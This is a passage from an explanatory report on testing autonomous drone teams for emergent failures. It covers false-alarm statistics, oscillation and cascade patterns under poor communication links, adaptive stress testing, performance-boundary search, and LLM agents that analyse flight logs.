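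Checking every minute causes many more false alarms. Over a 35-minute mission, 20 measures give 700 checks, so ranges that contain 99% of ordinary values would produce about seven false alarms per flight. If the alarm threshold for each check is the highest value in any simulated flight at that minute, testers would need about 14,000 simulated flights to keep the chance of a false alarm near 5%. They can get the same protection with far fewer simulations by comparing each measure's highest value over the whole flight with its highest value in each simulated flight. That leaves 20 comparisons, so 400 simulated flights are enough (20/401 ≈ 5%), provided the simulator is accurate.

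Strict alarms miss small or rare patterns, so a team may prefer loose alarms followed by a second flight. If the time-blocked measure sets off an alarm on Monday, the testers name it as the one to check before they fly the scenario again on Tuesday. With a 95% range, chance alone would set off the same alarm again only one time in 20. If the alarm doesn't recur, the pattern may still be real but infrequent, so the testers should keep the log.

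### Patterns that appear only when links are poor

Broken or slow links can produce patterns that full links would prevent. Oscillation is the easiest to calculate. Suppose one drone follows another and each second corrects half of the spacing error given by its latest information. It starts 20 meters too far back. The table shows its error in meters when its information is current and when it is three seconds old, with negative numbers meaning too close:

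| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current information | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information three seconds old | 20 | 0 | −20 | −25 | −10 | 15 | 30 |

The follower settles within a few seconds when its information is current, and overshoots slightly before settling when the information is one second old. With older information, it keeps correcting errors that no longer exist, and the swings grow. A test at only one message delay could therefore miss the problem. Drones can also oscillate by trading tasks back and forth after two groups reconnect.

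Clustering can come from a rule as simple as "fly to the nearest cell that nobody has claimed." When communication links work fully, six aircraft taking off from the same field quickly claim six different cells. If their claims don't get through, all six fly to the same cell. An observer might mistake the tight group for a deliberate formation.

A cascade starts with a small failure and spreads. Suppose six aircraft are spaced along a valley, each within range only of its immediate neighbors. An aircraft flies back to base if it receives nothing for a minute from the neighbor nearer home. The radio on aircraft 3 fails at minute 10 and recovers 70 seconds later, but aircraft 4 turns back at minute 11 and is soon out of range of aircraft 5. Aircraft 5 turns back about a minute after losing contact, and then aircraft 6 does the same. The 70-second fault has removed three healthy aircraft from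 the mission, though a 50-second fault would have removed none.

To find unexpected group behavior, testers can run each scenario with full communication links and with poor ones, then look for group measures that leave their normal range only when links are poor. The start time and length of each outage matter, so testers need a way to search many possible outage schedules.

### Searching for failures before flight

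Adaptive stress testing automates such a search in simulation. Lee, Mengshoel and Saksena (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use it to find the most likely path to a failure. The testers first define the failure, such as two aircraft colliding. A program then chooses disturbances step by step, such as which messages to lose, and learns from each simulated run which choices bring the failure closer. It doesn't need to know how the software under test works. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

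maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

where s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the disturbance applied, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures.

Including the probability matters because it is easy to make a team fail by losing every message, but such a failure reveals little. Suppose a mission depends on 20 messages, each with an independent 25% chance of being lost. Each additional loss makes a sequence a third as likely (0.25/0.75 = 1/3). If all other messages arrive, a failure that takes three particular losses is therefore about 20,000 times more likely than one that takes 12 (3⁹ = 19,683).

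The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure sequence. In this example, the sequence with exactly those three losses has a probability of about 1 in 8,500. But if those losses cause failure regardless of what happens to the other 17 messages, the team fails in 1.6% of missions (0.25³). Testers need ordinary random runs to estimate the failure rate.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, and suggest using it to compare software versions. A drone test team could use it to compare how the same software behaves with full links and with intermittent links, to find failures like the valley cascade.

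Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied adaptive stress testing to software that predicts an aircraft's path in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. That is encouraging for testing a team of drones, but one aircraft's navigation software has far fewer interactions to search than a team of drones does.

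The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory searches for performance boundaries, where small changes in a scenario sharply change the result. Its software, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, starts with simulated scenarios and builds a rough model of how the results vary. It then picks new scenarios where the model predicts mixed results and few similar scenarios have been run. Finally, it pairs similar scenarios that had different outcomes. In one example, moving an obstacle slightly determined whether an underwater vehicle hit it or avoided it and turned for home.

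Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, studied how random errors affect these boundaries. They simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, varying the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a forbidden area. The vehicle could detect the obstacle with sonar, but it had to rely on its own drifting position estimate to avoid the forbidden area. One scenario, run three times, gave three different results: complete success, a safe trip that failed the mission, and a completed mission that broke a safety limit. A single run per scenario would have put the boundary in the wrong place.

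As the drift increased, the boundary between passing and failing runs widened until it covered the whole test space. At the highest noise levels in a simplified model, the search did no better than spreading scenarios evenly. Mullins and colleagues got clearer boundaries by grouping runs by distances instead of by pass or fail. Two runs on either side of a pass-fail boundary followed almost the same route, but one touched the forbidden area. In a pair found by distance, the vehicle decided to return at a different point in each run, which is more useful for understanding its decisions. A drone test team could likewise group flights by task transfers or time blocked and examine the small, unusual groups.

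The underwater study involved one vehicle, while *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) applied an automated failure search to simulated swarms under two control algorithms. Mission length and obstacle positions stayed fixed, and the simulation had no wind or other environmental noise. The researchers expect the method to work with other algorithms and missions. Noise may be a harder test than either, given how much it blurred the boundaries in the underwater study.

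Any search can also find failures that exist only in the simulator. A search for congestion in BBN's simulator could have led testers to the fortified building, where the real drones would never have become congested. Testers should therefore fly at least some of the scenarios a search finds, starting with the most likely ones.

### Learned behavior and language models

Language models have begun to help with testing. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes AI agents that set up simulated missions and analyze the flight logs. The agents analyze one drone at a time, and the researchers plan to extend the tool to swarms because the leading flight-analysis tools are also limited to single drones. Such a tool could detect a failed sensor but would probably miss two aircraft passing responsibility for a truck back and forth,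 since each aircraft's log looks correct by itself.

Some of these methods would be harder to use with teams that learn their behavior or use a language model to choose actions. A learned policy may have no separate takeover rule to switch off, but testers can still withhold one kind of message and see whether the crowding stops. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so the replay has to include its recorded outputs. If crowding occurs in two of ten repeats, a single repeat without it is weak evidence that a repair worked.

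### Why no campaign can rule out surprises

Mullins and colleagues say it is impossible to explore every configuration of a system and its environment. By their figures, 40,000 scenarios spread evenly over five variables cover about eight values of each. Covering ten variables just as densely would take 1.6 billion scenarios (40,000²), or 16 billion runs if each scenario is run ten times. Six aircraft have 30 one-way links between them. Each link can be up or down, so there are about a billion possible combinations (2³⁰) at a single moment, and varying the timing adds more.

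A search can focus on scenarios near a failure, but testers have to define the failure first. A program that searches only for collisions would not flag a run in which the aircraft pass a task back and forth for four minutes without colliding.

Random flights are similarly limited, because even 299 flights without an alarm are evidence only about the measures that testers watched. If nobody counted task transfers, two aircraft could have passed responsibility for the same truck back and forth in every flight without triggering an alarm.
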